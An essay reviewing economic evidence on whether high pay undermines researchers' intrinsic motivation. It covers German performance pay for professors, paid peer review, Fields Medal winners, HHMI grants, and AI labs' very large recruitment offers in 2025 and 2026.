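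Scientists also sort themselves into jobs before any employer has paid them. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary than students who preferred academic careers. So if industrial scientists care more about money than professors do, we can't conclude that their salaries made them that way.

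### Caring about money and ideas at once

Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, found little sign that scientists who care more about money care less about ideas, although crowding theory can give that impression. They used US government surveys of 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who did research and development in private firms. In 2001 these people rated the importance of seven features of a job on a scale from 1 to 4. Intellectual challenge had the highest average rating (3.75), followed by independence (3.56) and salary (3.49). The ratings of challenge and salary were almost uncorrelated (0.01). But most people gave challenge the highest possible rating, so the scale would have missed many differences in how much they valued it.

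In 2003, the same people reported how many US patent applications had named them as inventors in the previous five years. Scientists who scored one standard deviation higher on desire for challenge and independence had 19 percent more applications, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on desire for salary had about 16 percent more. Those with a stronger desire for responsibility had fewer, perhaps because people who want to manage spend less time in the lab.

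Longer hours don't explain these results. People who worked 59 hours a week had many more patent applications than people who worked 40, but when Sauermann and Cohen took hours into account, the links between motives and patents barely changed. They suspect that motives affect how people work, such as which problems they choose or how hard they think about them.

Sauermann and Cohen say that their survey's measures don't allow a test of crowding out. They measured how much people care about money in general, and someone can care about money without losing interest in a problem when she is paid to work on it. We also don't know how the firms paid the scientists, although the results for salary and challenge held up in comparisons of people within the same firm. The survey does count against the simpler idea that a scientist who wants a high salary must be less interested in the work. A foundation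 shouldn't assume that a mathematician who asks about the fee has lost her curiosity.

### How Germany changed its professors' pay

The best evidence on what happens when scientists' pay changes comes from a reform of German universities. Under the old system, a professor's salary rose with age until she was 49. Only professors in the highest grade could earn bonuses, and only when another university made them an offer. A law of February 2002 introduced a flat basic wage plus performance bonuses, and every state had to adopt it by January 2005. The bonuses could more than double a professor's monthly wage. In 2006, 77 percent of professors in the new system received one, compared with an estimated 16.5 percent in the old system. Average pay was supposed to stay the same, so the reform mainly changed what pay depended on.

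Most of the bonus money went to professors whom a university wanted to attract or keep. They usually needed a rival offer to negotiate such a bonus, and universities judged them on their publications, grants, prizes and teaching. They had no contractual right to more money for their next paper, but a better record would probably bring a better offer, an incentive economists call a career concern. Universities also gave smaller bonuses for performance in a professor's current post, sometimes under agreements that set targets for publications and grants over three to five years.

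Professors appointed from 2005 joined the new system, while those with existing contracts stayed on age-related pay unless they moved or renegotiated. Ytsma compared 2,844 academics who started their first tenured post in 2005, 2006 or 2007 with 3,197 who had started theirs in the three years before. She looked at how much each group's output changed after the reform was announced in 2002. For example, if the later group went from 2.5 to 3.4 papers a year and the earlier group from 2.5 to 3.1, the estimated effect of performance pay would be the difference between the two increases, or 0.3 papers a year.

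This measures the effort effect because Ytsma compared academics with their own earlier selves. If the later group had just been more talented, its members would have published more both before and after 2002. She also found no sign that good researchers had arranged to get tenure on one side of the 2005 boundary, which would have made the comparison misleading. People appointed just before the boundary had not published unusually much to get in early, and productive academics were no more likely to get tenure after it. The results were similar when she grouped academics by the usual age for getting tenure rather than by when they actually got it.

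She studied the selection effect among professors who already had tenure under the old system, because only they could choose whether to switch.

### More papers, but no more of the best ones

The later group published about 18 percent more in response to the reform, or almost one extra paper every three years. When Ytsma weighted papers by the journal's impact factor (roughly, how often other researchers cite its recent articles), the increase was 14 percent, and total citations also rose by about 14 percent. These may be underestimates because a few people in the earlier group later switched to performance pay. Leaving them out gave increases of 17 to 23 percent.

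The average paper got worse, appearing in a journal with a 9 percent lower impact factor and receiving about 10 percent fewer citations, although the fall in citations was only marginally significant. The extra papers were of low to medium quality, and academics did not produce more of the most cited papers. They do not seem to have inflated their paper counts by splitting their work into shorter papers or adding co-authors.

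A fall in average quality doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's good work suffered. If a professor usually writes two papers that get 40 citations each, and now adds a third that gets 10, her average drops from 40 to 30, even though her first two papers are as good as before and her total rises from 80 to 90. To find out whether the reform reduced the amount of good work, we need to know who wrote the extra papers and whether anyone wrote fewer excellent ones.

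Ytsma ranked academics within their fields by their publications from 1999 to 2001, before the reform. The table shows how the response differed by rank. She grouped the bottom half together because the typical academic published nothing in a given year. The sixth decile is missing because it was too small for a reliable estimate.

| Output before the reform | Change in number of papers | Change in papers among the most-cited tenth |
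|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 24% more | No clear change |
| Seventh tenth | 24% more | No clear change |
| Eighth tenth | No clear change | 25% fewer |
| Ninth tenth | No clear change | 32% fewer |
| Top tenth | 22% more | No clear change |

The least productive half of researchers wrote more, but most of their additional papers were among the least cited. The top tenth also wrote more, and their additional papers were in the middle of the citation range. The main loss was among good researchers just below the top tenth, who wrote no more papers than before and fewer excellent ones.

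With so many separate comparisons, some of the differences could be due to chance, so we shouldn't rely too much on the exact percentages. But Ytsma found the same general pattern with other measures, and when she left out people who switched systems.

She also compared the wording of each paper's abstract with the abstracts of papers from the three years before and after it. A paper is probably novel if few earlier ones resemble it, and has probably been influential if many later ones do. The researchers just below the top produced more papers that were very novel but that almost nobody followed up, so playing safe probably doesn't explain why they wrote fewer important ones. Perhaps they rushed ambitious ideas into print before working them out properly. The top tenth seem more likely to have played safe, since their extra papers were less novel and got a fair amount of follow-up.

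### Lost interest or a shift to what universities can count?

When Ytsma writes of the "crowding out" of quality, she means that effort on quantity displaced effort on quality. Researchers could shift their effort this way without losing interest in their subject, so the loss of excellent papers doesn't show that payment undermined their intrinsic motivation.

In her model, a university wants to hire able people but can't observe ability directly, so it judges them by how much they publish and how good the work is. Quality is much harder to judge than quantity, so the university relies more on the number of papers. An ambitious academic therefore strengthens her position in her next salary negotiation more by writing another paper than by improving the one she has.

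Let *R*ₙ be the career reward for a little more effort on the number of papers, and *R*_q the reward for a little more effort on their quality. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be how far effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. If we leave out the smaller explicit bonuses, the change in effort on quality compared with a flat wage is

(*R*_q − *d* × *R*ₙ) / (1 − *d*²)

Effort on quality falls if *d* × *R*ₙ is larger than *R*_q. In the model, the relative size of the two rewards depends on how noisy the measures are. If the measure of quality has four times the variance of the count, the reward for quantity is four times as large as the reward for quality. If *R*ₙ is 4, *R*_q is 1 and *d* is one half, effort on quality changes by (1 − 2)/0.75, a fall of about 1.3 units, while effort on quantity rises by (4 − 0.5)/0.75, or about 4.7 units. If universities could measure both equally well,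 so that both rewards were 1, both kinds of effort would rise by about 0.7 units.

In this model, interest in the work is one source of the effort that academics make on a flat wage. Ytsma assumes that performance pay does not change this baseline effort, so the model predicts that quality can fall even if nobody loses interest.

Some of the results fit this explanation better than crowding out. Quality is probably harder to measure in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, so under the model it should suffer more there. Average journal quality seemed to fall further in those fields, though the difference was only marginally significant. Some experiments in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's survey suggest that payment does the most damage to people with the strongest intrinsic motivation. If so, we might expect the best researchers' work to suffer most, but the top tenth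 showed no clear loss of quality. That isn't conclusive, because the most productive people aren't always the most devoted, and the reform probably changed their incentives least, since many could already get bonuses or attractive offers from abroad.

The model can also fit many different results. Depending on how much academics dislike risk and how noisy the measures are, it allows quality to rise or fall and the response to vary with ability in several ways, so the German results were unlikely to contradict it. Nobody asked the professors whether they still enjoyed their research, so a loss of interest might also have contributed, and the price effect could have hidden that loss in the number of papers.

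I still put more weight on the shift to what universities can count, because it explains the fall in quality on its own. If this is the cause, a university could reduce the problem by finding better ways to judge quality or by looking at fewer papers when it hires. If the professors had lost interest, though, better measurement might make them feel even more controlled.

### What did direct bonuses add?

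Crowding theory gives the most reason to worry about explicit rewards for results, such as a cash bonus for each publication. The closest equivalent in the German system was the bonus for performance in a professor's current post. Universities published the criteria and amounts for these bonuses, and a target agreement could specify how many publications, and of what type, a professor had to produce to keep the bonus.

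Ytsma could separate the effect of these bonuses from that of career concerns because the two took effect at different times. From 2002, any academic who expected to get tenure under the new system had a reason to improve her record, but she could receive the explicit bonuses only once she had a tenured post. Output rose soon after the announcement, with no further change in quantity or quality when the explicit bonuses began.

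There is no sign that paying professors directly for results did harm, but it doesn't seem to have done any good either. Ytsma attributes this to the explicit bonuses being much smaller than the negotiated ones. Up to 2008, about three-quarters of the bonus money was for attracting or keeping professors. Her estimate is also an average over universities with very different rules, so it doesn't show what a large, simple payment per paper would do. But in her model, a fee that is the same for every paper doesn't reward quality, so professors shift some effort away from it.

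The timing also matters for fixed payments. The German academics responded mostly to offers they hoped to get later, from universities that had promised them nothing. Even with Colbourn's $5 million, the mathematician might want another fellowship or a good post when the year ended. If the people filling those posts count papers, she has a reason to write papers, whatever the terms of her contract.

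### Who chose performance pay?

Professors who already had tenure could move to the new system by changing posts or renegotiating their contracts, but only about 1.4 percent of them did so each year after 2004. The most productive quarter switched more often than the rest.

Productive professors get more offers anyway, so this alone doesn't show that performance pay attracted them. Ytsma used professors appointed after 2004 as a comparison group, because they were already in the new system and could change jobs without changing how their pay worked. More productive professors were more likely to change contracts in both groups, but productivity made more difference among those for whom a new contract also meant performance pay. For them, a one-standard-deviation increase in productivity raised the rate of changing contracts by 11 to 20 percent more than it did in the comparison group.

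She found further support in the ages of those who switched. Basic pay in the old system rose with age, so older professors gave up more of it by leaving and would need to expect larger bonuses to make up for the loss. The older professors who switched did tend to be especially productive.

This is good evidence that performance pay appeals to productive researchers. It is less informative about whether performance pay brings new people into science, because everyone in the comparison already had a tenured job. Ytsma's data also don't show whether productive professors publish a great deal because they love their subject or because they are ambitious. Studies of public-service jobs are more useful for that question, because economists have measured applicants' motives directly.

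### Paying journal referees

Scientists also referee papers submitted to journals, usually without pay. Chetty and colleagues observe in their summary for VoxEU that a referee gains little from writing a good report quickly, while the paper's authors and society may gain a lot. If payment easily destroys scientists' sense of duty, the effect should be visible when journals pay referees.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, tested this by randomly assigning 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. One group had the usual six weeks to write a report, a second had four weeks, and a third had four weeks and earned $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publicly post how long each referee took.

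The shorter deadline made referees considerably faster without payment, and the $100 cut the typical referee's time by about another eight days. Posting referees' times had a smaller effect overall. It worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to money and deadlines, perhaps because they care more about their reputation than about $100.

The experimenters then stopped paying and kept tracking the referees, as Deci had done with his puzzles. Referees who had earned cash were no slower afterwards than those who had been given only the four-week deadline. Payment also had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review, the quality of their reports or how quickly they reviewed for other journals. The last result is useful because referees who had come to expect money might have kept working quickly for the journal that had paid them and neglected those that hadn't.

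I think this is the strongest evidence against crowding out among scientists. The experiment was large and randomized, and the referees were doing real professional work. The $100 payment was small for an economist's time and depended on meeting a deadline, two features that crowding theorists warn about. But the experiment tested whether people do their duty promptly. Few referees review papers for fun, and a researcher who still sends in her reports on time might lose some curiosity about her own subject if someone paid her for results.

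Two medical and biological journals have since tried larger payments. From September 2023 to March 2024, *Critical Care Medicine* alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 and offering them nothing. According to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, a summary of a *Nature* news report, 53 percent of those offered money agreed to review, compared with 48 percent of the others, and paid reviews arrived about a day sooner. The journal invited 715 people in all, so the five-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no hint that the offer put reviewers off.

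The other journal, *Biology Open*, reported a much larger effect. Paid reviews took an average of 4.6 working days, compared with 38 days for unpaid ones. Journal Metrics reports that the editors' decisions on papers did not appear to change. But EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) explains that the journal recruited its 80 paid reviewers in advance and that they had committed to replying quickly. We can't tell how much of the extra speed came from the money and how much from this selection. The trial also covered only 20 manuscripts.

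*Biology Open* tried paying reviewers in two ways, one resembling a fee and the other a salary. Some reviewers received £220 for each manuscript. Others received £600 a quarter and had to accept every request, up to three. A larger trial that randomly assigned reviewers to these two arrangements could test whether scientists respond differently to a retainer and to payment for each piece of work. The trial would be more informative if the journal later asked both groups to review without pay.

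### Is science at special risk?

Pénin warns about performance pay on the grounds that scientists have many motives besides salary. If a bonus weakened their curiosity, the loss might be hard to notice, because curious people do useful things that nobody measures, such as checking a result they could have left alone.

The first part of his argument holds up fairly well. Stern's biologists gave up money for scientific freedom, and scientists in firms rated intellectual challenge above salary. Yet many of the young scientists in the later surveys didn't much mind whether they could publish, so the risk can't be the same for everyone. If abler scientists are also more attached to open science, as those surveys suggest, the risk may be greatest among the people a funder most wants. These findings don't show whether Fields medallists and other very accomplished researchers respond differently,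 since even the top tenth of German academics is a much broader group.

The rest of the argument has much less support. Performance pay made German academics publish more, and the referees worked no more slowly after their payments stopped. These results don't rule out a hidden loss of interest, particularly in Germany, where the bonuses continued, so nobody could see what academics would have done without them. But they make it unlikely that ordinary bonuses cause scientists to stop trying.

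Performance pay can also draw good researchers away from their best work, even if they remain as curious as ever, so Pénin was right to worry about it. A foundation could avoid part of that problem by paying the mathematician a fixed sum and telling her it won't judge her by how many papers she writes. It would have less control over how she is judged by universities that might hire her afterwards.

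## Do the findings hold for the most accomplished researchers?

The experiments on students, small children, sales workers and journal referees provide little direct evidence about winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, or about scientists of similar rank. A direct test would be difficult because there are so few such people. Only 52 had won the medal by 2013. Deci and colleagues found that expected rewards reduced free-choice time by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 120 paid and 120 unpaid mathematicians to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

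We therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Economists have compared what eminent scientists publish after a major prize or a generous grant with what similar scientists publish without one. A few mathematicians have also explained why they changed jobs. Publication records can show that a scientist writes less or has changed subject, but not that she enjoys the work less. We might learn that from her own account, though people who have just taken a new job tend to speak well of it.

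### What happens after a Fields Medal

The Fields Medal goes to two, three or four mathematicians every four years, all of them under 40. It comes with only about $15,000, but winners can expect better job offers, more invitations and easier funding. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, treat it as a large increase in wealth, broadly defined. It resembles a large unconditional payment in that the winner keeps it even if she never proves another theorem.

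To find out what the medal changes, Borjas and Doran compared 47 medallists with 43 similar mathematicians who had not won, before and after the year each person won or had a last chance to win. They chose the 43 from people who had won at least one of six other major mathematics prizes, keeping those whose early work other mathematicians cited most. There are plenty of similar mathematicians without the medal because the age limit and the four-year cycle exclude people almost arbitrarily. Oded Schramm, for example, would almost certainly have won in 2002, but he was born about three weeks too early to be eligible.

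Until that year, both groups published three to four papers a year. Afterwards the contenders continued at about the same rate, while the medallists published less. After adjusting for age, calendar year and lasting differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimate that winning reduced output by about 24 percent in years when a mathematician published anything. Winners also became about 12 percentage points more likely to publish nothing in a given year. Their papers attracted fewer citations, and their work was less likely to rank among the most cited in mathematics in a given year.

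Two of the six prizes, the Abel and the Wolf, usually go to older mathematicians, which may bias the comparison. Mathematicians who kept doing excellent work after 40 were more likely to win one and so count as contenders, which would make the medallists look worse. However, the results were similar when Borjas and Doran left out everyone who had won either prize.

The medallists also changed what they worked on. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields. For each mathematician, Borjas and Doran took the two fields in which he had published most while eligible for the medal, added the fifteen fields most closely related to each, and counted any paper outside them as a move into an unfamiliar field. Before the medal year, about 5 percent of papers in each group were such moves. Afterwards the figure was 10 percent for the contenders and 25 percent for the medallists.

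Such moves take time, since a mathematician has to learn new tools and can't rely as much on intuition. In Borjas and Doran's rough calculation, winning raised the share of papers in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points, or 0.6 extra papers a year for someone writing four. Each took about 0.2 years longer to prepare, so the moves used up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of work per year. That 12 percent loss of working time would account for half of the 24 percent fall in output. Their estimates of the delay ranged from 0.16 to 0.23 years, so the true share could be somewhat below or above half.

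### Lost drive or freedom used?

Borjas and Doran suggest that the medallists may also have taken more time off, as people often do when they become richer. But they had no data on working hours, so the unexplained half of the fall could also reflect time spent on lectures, committees or problems too hard to yield a paper.

A crowding theorist might see an undermining effect here. A medallist who puts aside number theory to think about biology looks, by the free-choice measure, like a student who puts down the Soma cube to read a magazine. After winning the medal, he may have concluded that he had been doing number theory to get it.

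The contenders make this unlikely. They had been working with the same prize in view, and they lost their chance of it at a comparable age. If the hope of a medal had replaced their interest in mathematics, their output should have fallen too. Cognitive evaluation theory also predicts that a competition will do the most harm to the people who lose it, whereas here the winners' output fell. (The contenders could still hope for other prizes, so they were not entirely free of outside rewards.)

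It seems more likely that many medallists used their security to follow interests that would previously have been too risky. After proving the theorem that helped win him the medal, Stephen Smale astonished a young physicist by saying he was working on oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which physicists study early in their training. His work on them became part of the mathematics of chaos theory. Borjas and Doran point out that Smale's reputation protected him from looking foolish. They name two other medallists, René Thom and David Mumford, who also went on to develop mathematics for distant subjects, and they found no equally well-known example among the contenders.

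These are the famous successes. On average, medallists' later papers were cited less than the contenders'. But fewer citations are poor evidence that a researcher has lost curiosity if he has just entered a field where he has no reputation.

The foundation may find a recent medallist more willing than an equally able colleague to spend a year on AI alignment, but the same freedom would let her move on to something else the year after. A fortune with no conditions would increase that freedom. Still, about three-quarters of medallists' later papers were in or near their old fields.

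### Patient funding for biologists

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third, knowing that his funding would probably end if it failed. It worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

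In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether more scientists would take such risks if failure had milder consequences. Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." The team studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organization that funds biologists. HHMI usually appoints them for five years, lets them change projects freely and gives them two more years of funding if it doesn't renew their appointments. An ordinary NIH grant typically lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew without results.

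HHMI chooses people who are already very successful, so comparing them with ordinary biologists would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 69 HHMI investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 348 biologists who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied mainly on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators before appointment, and measured how much each group's output changed.

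The HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by an estimated 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The investigators also wrote about 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. They moved further from their earlier topics, judging by the keywords on their papers.

The extra failures are hard to explain if HHMI simply picked the best scientists, because better scientists should have fewer failures. Taking bigger risks, however, should lead to more failures as well as more successes. HHMI's selectors may still be good at recognizing risk-takers, who would have branched out anyway, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

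It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the patient terms and how much from having more to spend. HHMI's research budgets are generous, and its investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than the others. Their laboratories may also have attracted better students. More money could easily explain some of the additional papers, but it is less obvious why it would make scientists change topics, especially since other research found that larger grants mostly expanded existing projects.

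These results don't show what a large personal fee would do. A biologist can use an HHMI budget to hire a postdoc but not to buy a house, so she has little reason to conclude that she is doing the research for the money. The results do support giving eminent researchers time and freedom, whatever they earn.

The HHMI results also suggest that the benefit takes several years to appear. HHMI investigators published at about the same rate as the comparison group for the first three years after appointment, and pulled ahead only after four or five. Colbourn's $5 million would buy one year, and a funder who judged the mathematician at the end of that year might conclude too early that the plan had failed.

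### Why did the biologists publish more and the medallists less?

Both groups explored new subjects, but their output moved in opposite directions. One likely reason is that biologists need staff and equipment, which HHMI paid for, while mathematicians need little of either to prove theorems. Borjas and Doran expect prizes to have a more positive effect on output in sciences where winning brings in research money.

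Another reason may be that HHMI investigators could still lose their appointments at review, whereas medallists face no such review. The first review was lenient. About 15 percent of investigators lost their appointments, and their achievements had little effect on the decision. At the second review, 28 percent of those who remained lost theirs, and achievement mattered a great deal. The lemonade-stand players who did best in Ederer and Manso's experiment also had freedom at first and a reward for success later.

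If this is right, complete security encourages exploration but leaves people free to publish less, while a distant and serious review may keep them productive without discouraging early risks. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is a guess. We also don't know whether the HHMI investigators found the second review controlling, because Azoulay and colleagues measured publications, not enjoyment.

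### Mathematicians who moved

The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies drew mathematicians away from universities, and pay was probably part of the reason. Its founder, Jim Simons, was a distinguished geometer who hired mathematicians and physicists to look for patterns in market prices. They changed subject completely, and some became very rich. But finding patterns in prices is also an absorbing problem, and we can't tell from the fund's success how many people turned it down. We also can't tell whether those who joined lost any interest in mathematics or had already grown tired of academic life.

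Laurent Lafforgue's move to the Chinese technology company Huawei is easier to follow, because he has described how his interests developed. He won the Fields Medal in 2002 for work connecting number theory and analysis. In *A mathematician’s journey with Grothendieck* (2025), the slides of a lecture in China, he traces his later interest in toposes to 2010, when a young researcher, Olivia Caramello, told him of a theorem about them. Alexander Grothendieck had introduced toposes as a very general notion of space.

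Seven years later, in 2017, Laurent Lafforgue began talking to Huawei's researchers, according to *Laurent Lafforgue joins Huawei Technologies France*, an announcement by IHES, the French institute where he had been a professor since 2000. Huawei then funded a two-year project on toposes, and in 2019 he became the first holder of a Huawei chair at the institute. According to IHES's *Launch of the Huawei Young Talents program*, Huawei gave €1 million for the chair and promised a further €6 million over ten years, mostly for young researchers. This money went to the institute, so it wasn't personal pay. In September 2021 he left to work for Huawei, and IHES says he did so to continue the same research.

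So he changed subjects years before he joined Huawei, and the company can't have caused the change. It hired someone who was already interested in what it wanted. The change fits the pattern that Borjas and Doran found among medallists, though one case proves little. His work did become more applied, and by 2025 he was lecturing on how toposes might help machines to learn.

Lafforgue gave intellectual reasons for joining Huawei. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Fields Medalist Lafforgue Makes Huawei Work Debut*, report that he described the move as a journey to explore a new world and said that Huawei had strategic thinking that was hard to achieve in academia. He said this in a video released by Huawei, where he would have been unlikely to name salary as his reason. But four years later he was working there on the same ideas, which suggests that he had not had a serious loss of interest.

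Huawei has also said that three other medallists joined it. Le Bruyn, in *Huawei and French mathematics*, names them as Maxim Kontsevich, Pierre-Louis Lions and Alessio Figalli, but suspects that the announcement was partly inaccurate. Their ties to the company may be much looser than Lafforgue's. Université Paris-Saclay's *Hong Wang, Permanent Professor at IHES, awarded the 2026 Fields Medal* still lists Kontsevich as a permanent professor at IHES, where he has been since 1995. An eminent mathematician can evidently work with a company without giving up an academic post, and more researchers might accept a funder's offer if it let them do this.

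Le Bruyn quotes an open letter in which Michel Broué and other French mathematicians asked colleagues to withdraw from Huawei's research centre in Paris because of the company's role in repression in Xinjiang. Their objection was to the company, and they might have had no problem with the same salaries from another employer, so the letter isn't evidence that high pay itself puts mathematicians off.

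The official explanation for some other moves has even less to do with pay. Ngô Bảo Châu, who won the Fields Medal in 2010, joined the University of Hong Kong in June 2026. The university says he hopes to help make Asia a new centre for mathematics, but this is weak evidence about his motives because universities rarely cite money when they announce that a famous professor has joined.

### Why eminent researchers might respond differently

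Eminent people may be less vulnerable to crowding out, partly because of their reputations. A medallist doesn't need to turn down a fee to prove that she cares about mathematics, just as Smale didn't need to avoid easy-looking physics to prove that he was clever. The medallists' greater willingness to enter unfamiliar fields gives this some support, but it concerns the risk of failure and doesn't show that colleagues would be as forgiving about a $5 million fee.

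Accomplished researchers with secure posts can also refuse a contract that is too controlling, or ask for different terms. Lafforgue tried working with Huawei for four years before he joined, and he continued to work on the same subject. Sauermann and Roach's surveys suggest that abler young scientists would want more pay to give up the freedom to publish, but the surveys don't show that the terms such people win protect their interest in the work.

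Strong interest in the work could make researchers either less or more susceptible to motivation crowding. Their interest may withstand payment when a task is challenging, as Dessi and Rustichini found, but Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's survey suggests that the most motivated people may have the most intrinsic motivation to lose. Ytsma's results for the top tenth of German academics don't resolve the question.

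Wealth could make payment more likely to backfire, even if it didn't affect a researcher's interest, because it weakens the price effect. In the earlier example based on Frey and Jegen's model, the mathematician worked three more hours a week when offered $80 an hour, even though each dollar took 25 cents off the value she put on an hour of the work. Suppose she is now rich, and a dollar of pay makes up for only 20 cents of the cost of her time. The change in her weekly hours is then 80 × (−0.25 + 0.20)/20 = −0.2. Her loss of interest is the same as before, but it now outweighs the attraction of the money, so she works twelve minutes less a week than she did unpaid.

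That is only an illustration, and there is little evidence that eminent researchers have all the money they want. Tenured professors cared less than other referees about the $100 that Chetty and colleagues offered, but $5 million might still change the life of a professor who is comfortable on her salary.

Finally, people who have spent decades choosing their own problems may react badly to being told what to work on. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for this kind of freedom, but they were at the start of their careers. The evidence on the most accomplished researchers is mostly anecdotal. AOL's *‘He was in mystic delirium’* recounts how Grothendieck left IHES in 1970 to protest against its funding from the defence ministry. His departure effectively ended his career as a leading mathematician. He gave up an ideal post on moral grounds, but the money went to the institute and not to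 him, so his case doesn't show that a personal fee would have made him any less fond of mathematics.

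## What have AI companies' very large pay offers shown?

Since mid-2025, AI companies have offered some researchers far more than the $5 million Colbourn suggested for a mathematician. Many of the people they approached worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, which both describe their mission as developing powerful AI responsibly. This is therefore the closest real case to offering a fortune to people who say they work for a cause. Unlike Colbourn's mathematicians, though, these researchers were already highly paid to work on AI, so they did not have to change subjects, and we can't compare their behaviour with an unpaid period.

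### What Meta offered

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a group called Superintelligence Labs to catch up with the company's rivals, and recruited for it personally. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) reports offers of up to $300 million over four years. Meta's research scientists typically earned about $400,000 a year at the time. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on language models, reportedly joined for more than $200 million over several years.

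Most of these figures come from unnamed sources or from competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Other reports denied that the offers included signing bonuses. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts at least 16 scientists and engineers who joined Meta from other companies, including ten from OpenAI. It confirms that new hires got a signing bonus, but reports that Meta offered none of the 16 as much as $300 million.

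The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, who runs the start-up, had refused to sell it to Zuckerberg. According to Reuters, he then approached more than a dozen of her employees. Tulloch's package could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only with top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's stock. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* reports that Meta's spokesman called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum.

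The headline figures also overstate how much richer people became by moving. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* explains that part of the money replaced stock that recruits gave up by leaving their old employers. Recruits also received Meta stock. Employees often have to wait before stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep, but Lutz reports that Meta's often vested immediately. Cognitive evaluation theory gives little reason to expect harm from stock that a recruit already owns, and more reason to worry about the bonuses in Tulloch's offer, if they depended on results.

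### "Missionaries will beat mercenaries"

Altman said in June 2025 that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. By the end of the month, four OpenAI researchers had accepted (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*). The number soon rose to at least eight, and Altman wrote to his staff that Meta had needed to go "quite far down their list" and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" (Wilkins, *Behind the Scenes, Sam Altman Is Absolutely Furious*).

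In the same message, Altman told them that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its research organization and that its stock had "much, much more upside" than Meta's. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also told staff that the company was "recalibrating comp", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. OpenAI later paid some people as much as $1.5 million to stay. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees. Altman evidently did not expect the mission alone to keep everyone at OpenAI.

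His slogan is a prediction that people who believe in a goal will do better work than people who come for the money. He offered no evidence for it, and he had an obvious reason to make those who left look second-rate. It would also be hard to test by comparing the two companies' AI models, because OpenAI paid its own staff very well and many of Meta's recruits had been working at OpenAI a few weeks earlier.

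In a July 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he would not match Meta's offers (The Singju Post, 2025). He said that Anthropic assigns each recruit to a pay level and does not negotiate. He argued that an employee whom Mark Zuckerberg happens to pick shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He thought that matching the offers would damage the company's culture, and that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he said can't be bought. He also doubted that Meta was getting the most enthusiastic people, which is a point about selection.

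Amodei's argument about fairness does not depend on crowding out. A researcher may resent a colleague's huge raise and work less because of it, even if her own pay and interest in the problem have not changed. Matching Meta's offers would also have been expensive for Anthropic, which had much less money, and a reputation for caring about the mission helps Anthropic recruit.

Anthropic paid high salaries even though it refused to match Meta's offers. Two of its visa applications listed base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to dev.ua, and TNW reports that its salaries were the highest in the industry by August 2026. Employees who stayed could also expect to gain from their stock. The company's value rose from $61.5 billion (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*) to nearly $1 trillion by July 2026 (Haranas,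 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). Stock worth $10 million at the first valuation would be worth about $160 million at the second, before accounting for any new shares issued. Nobody could be sure of such a gain in 2025, but some of those who refused to talk to Zuckerberg may have hoped for one.

By the following summer, Amodei reportedly had the opposite worry, that new recruits were coming to Anthropic for the money. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

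### Who left, and what reasons they gave

Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month, for reasons that were not public (The Decoder, 2025). Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, signed papers to go back to OpenAI within days of joining Meta. *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) reports that Meta named him chief AI scientist shortly afterwards. If the two events were connected, his position mattered to him as well as his pay.

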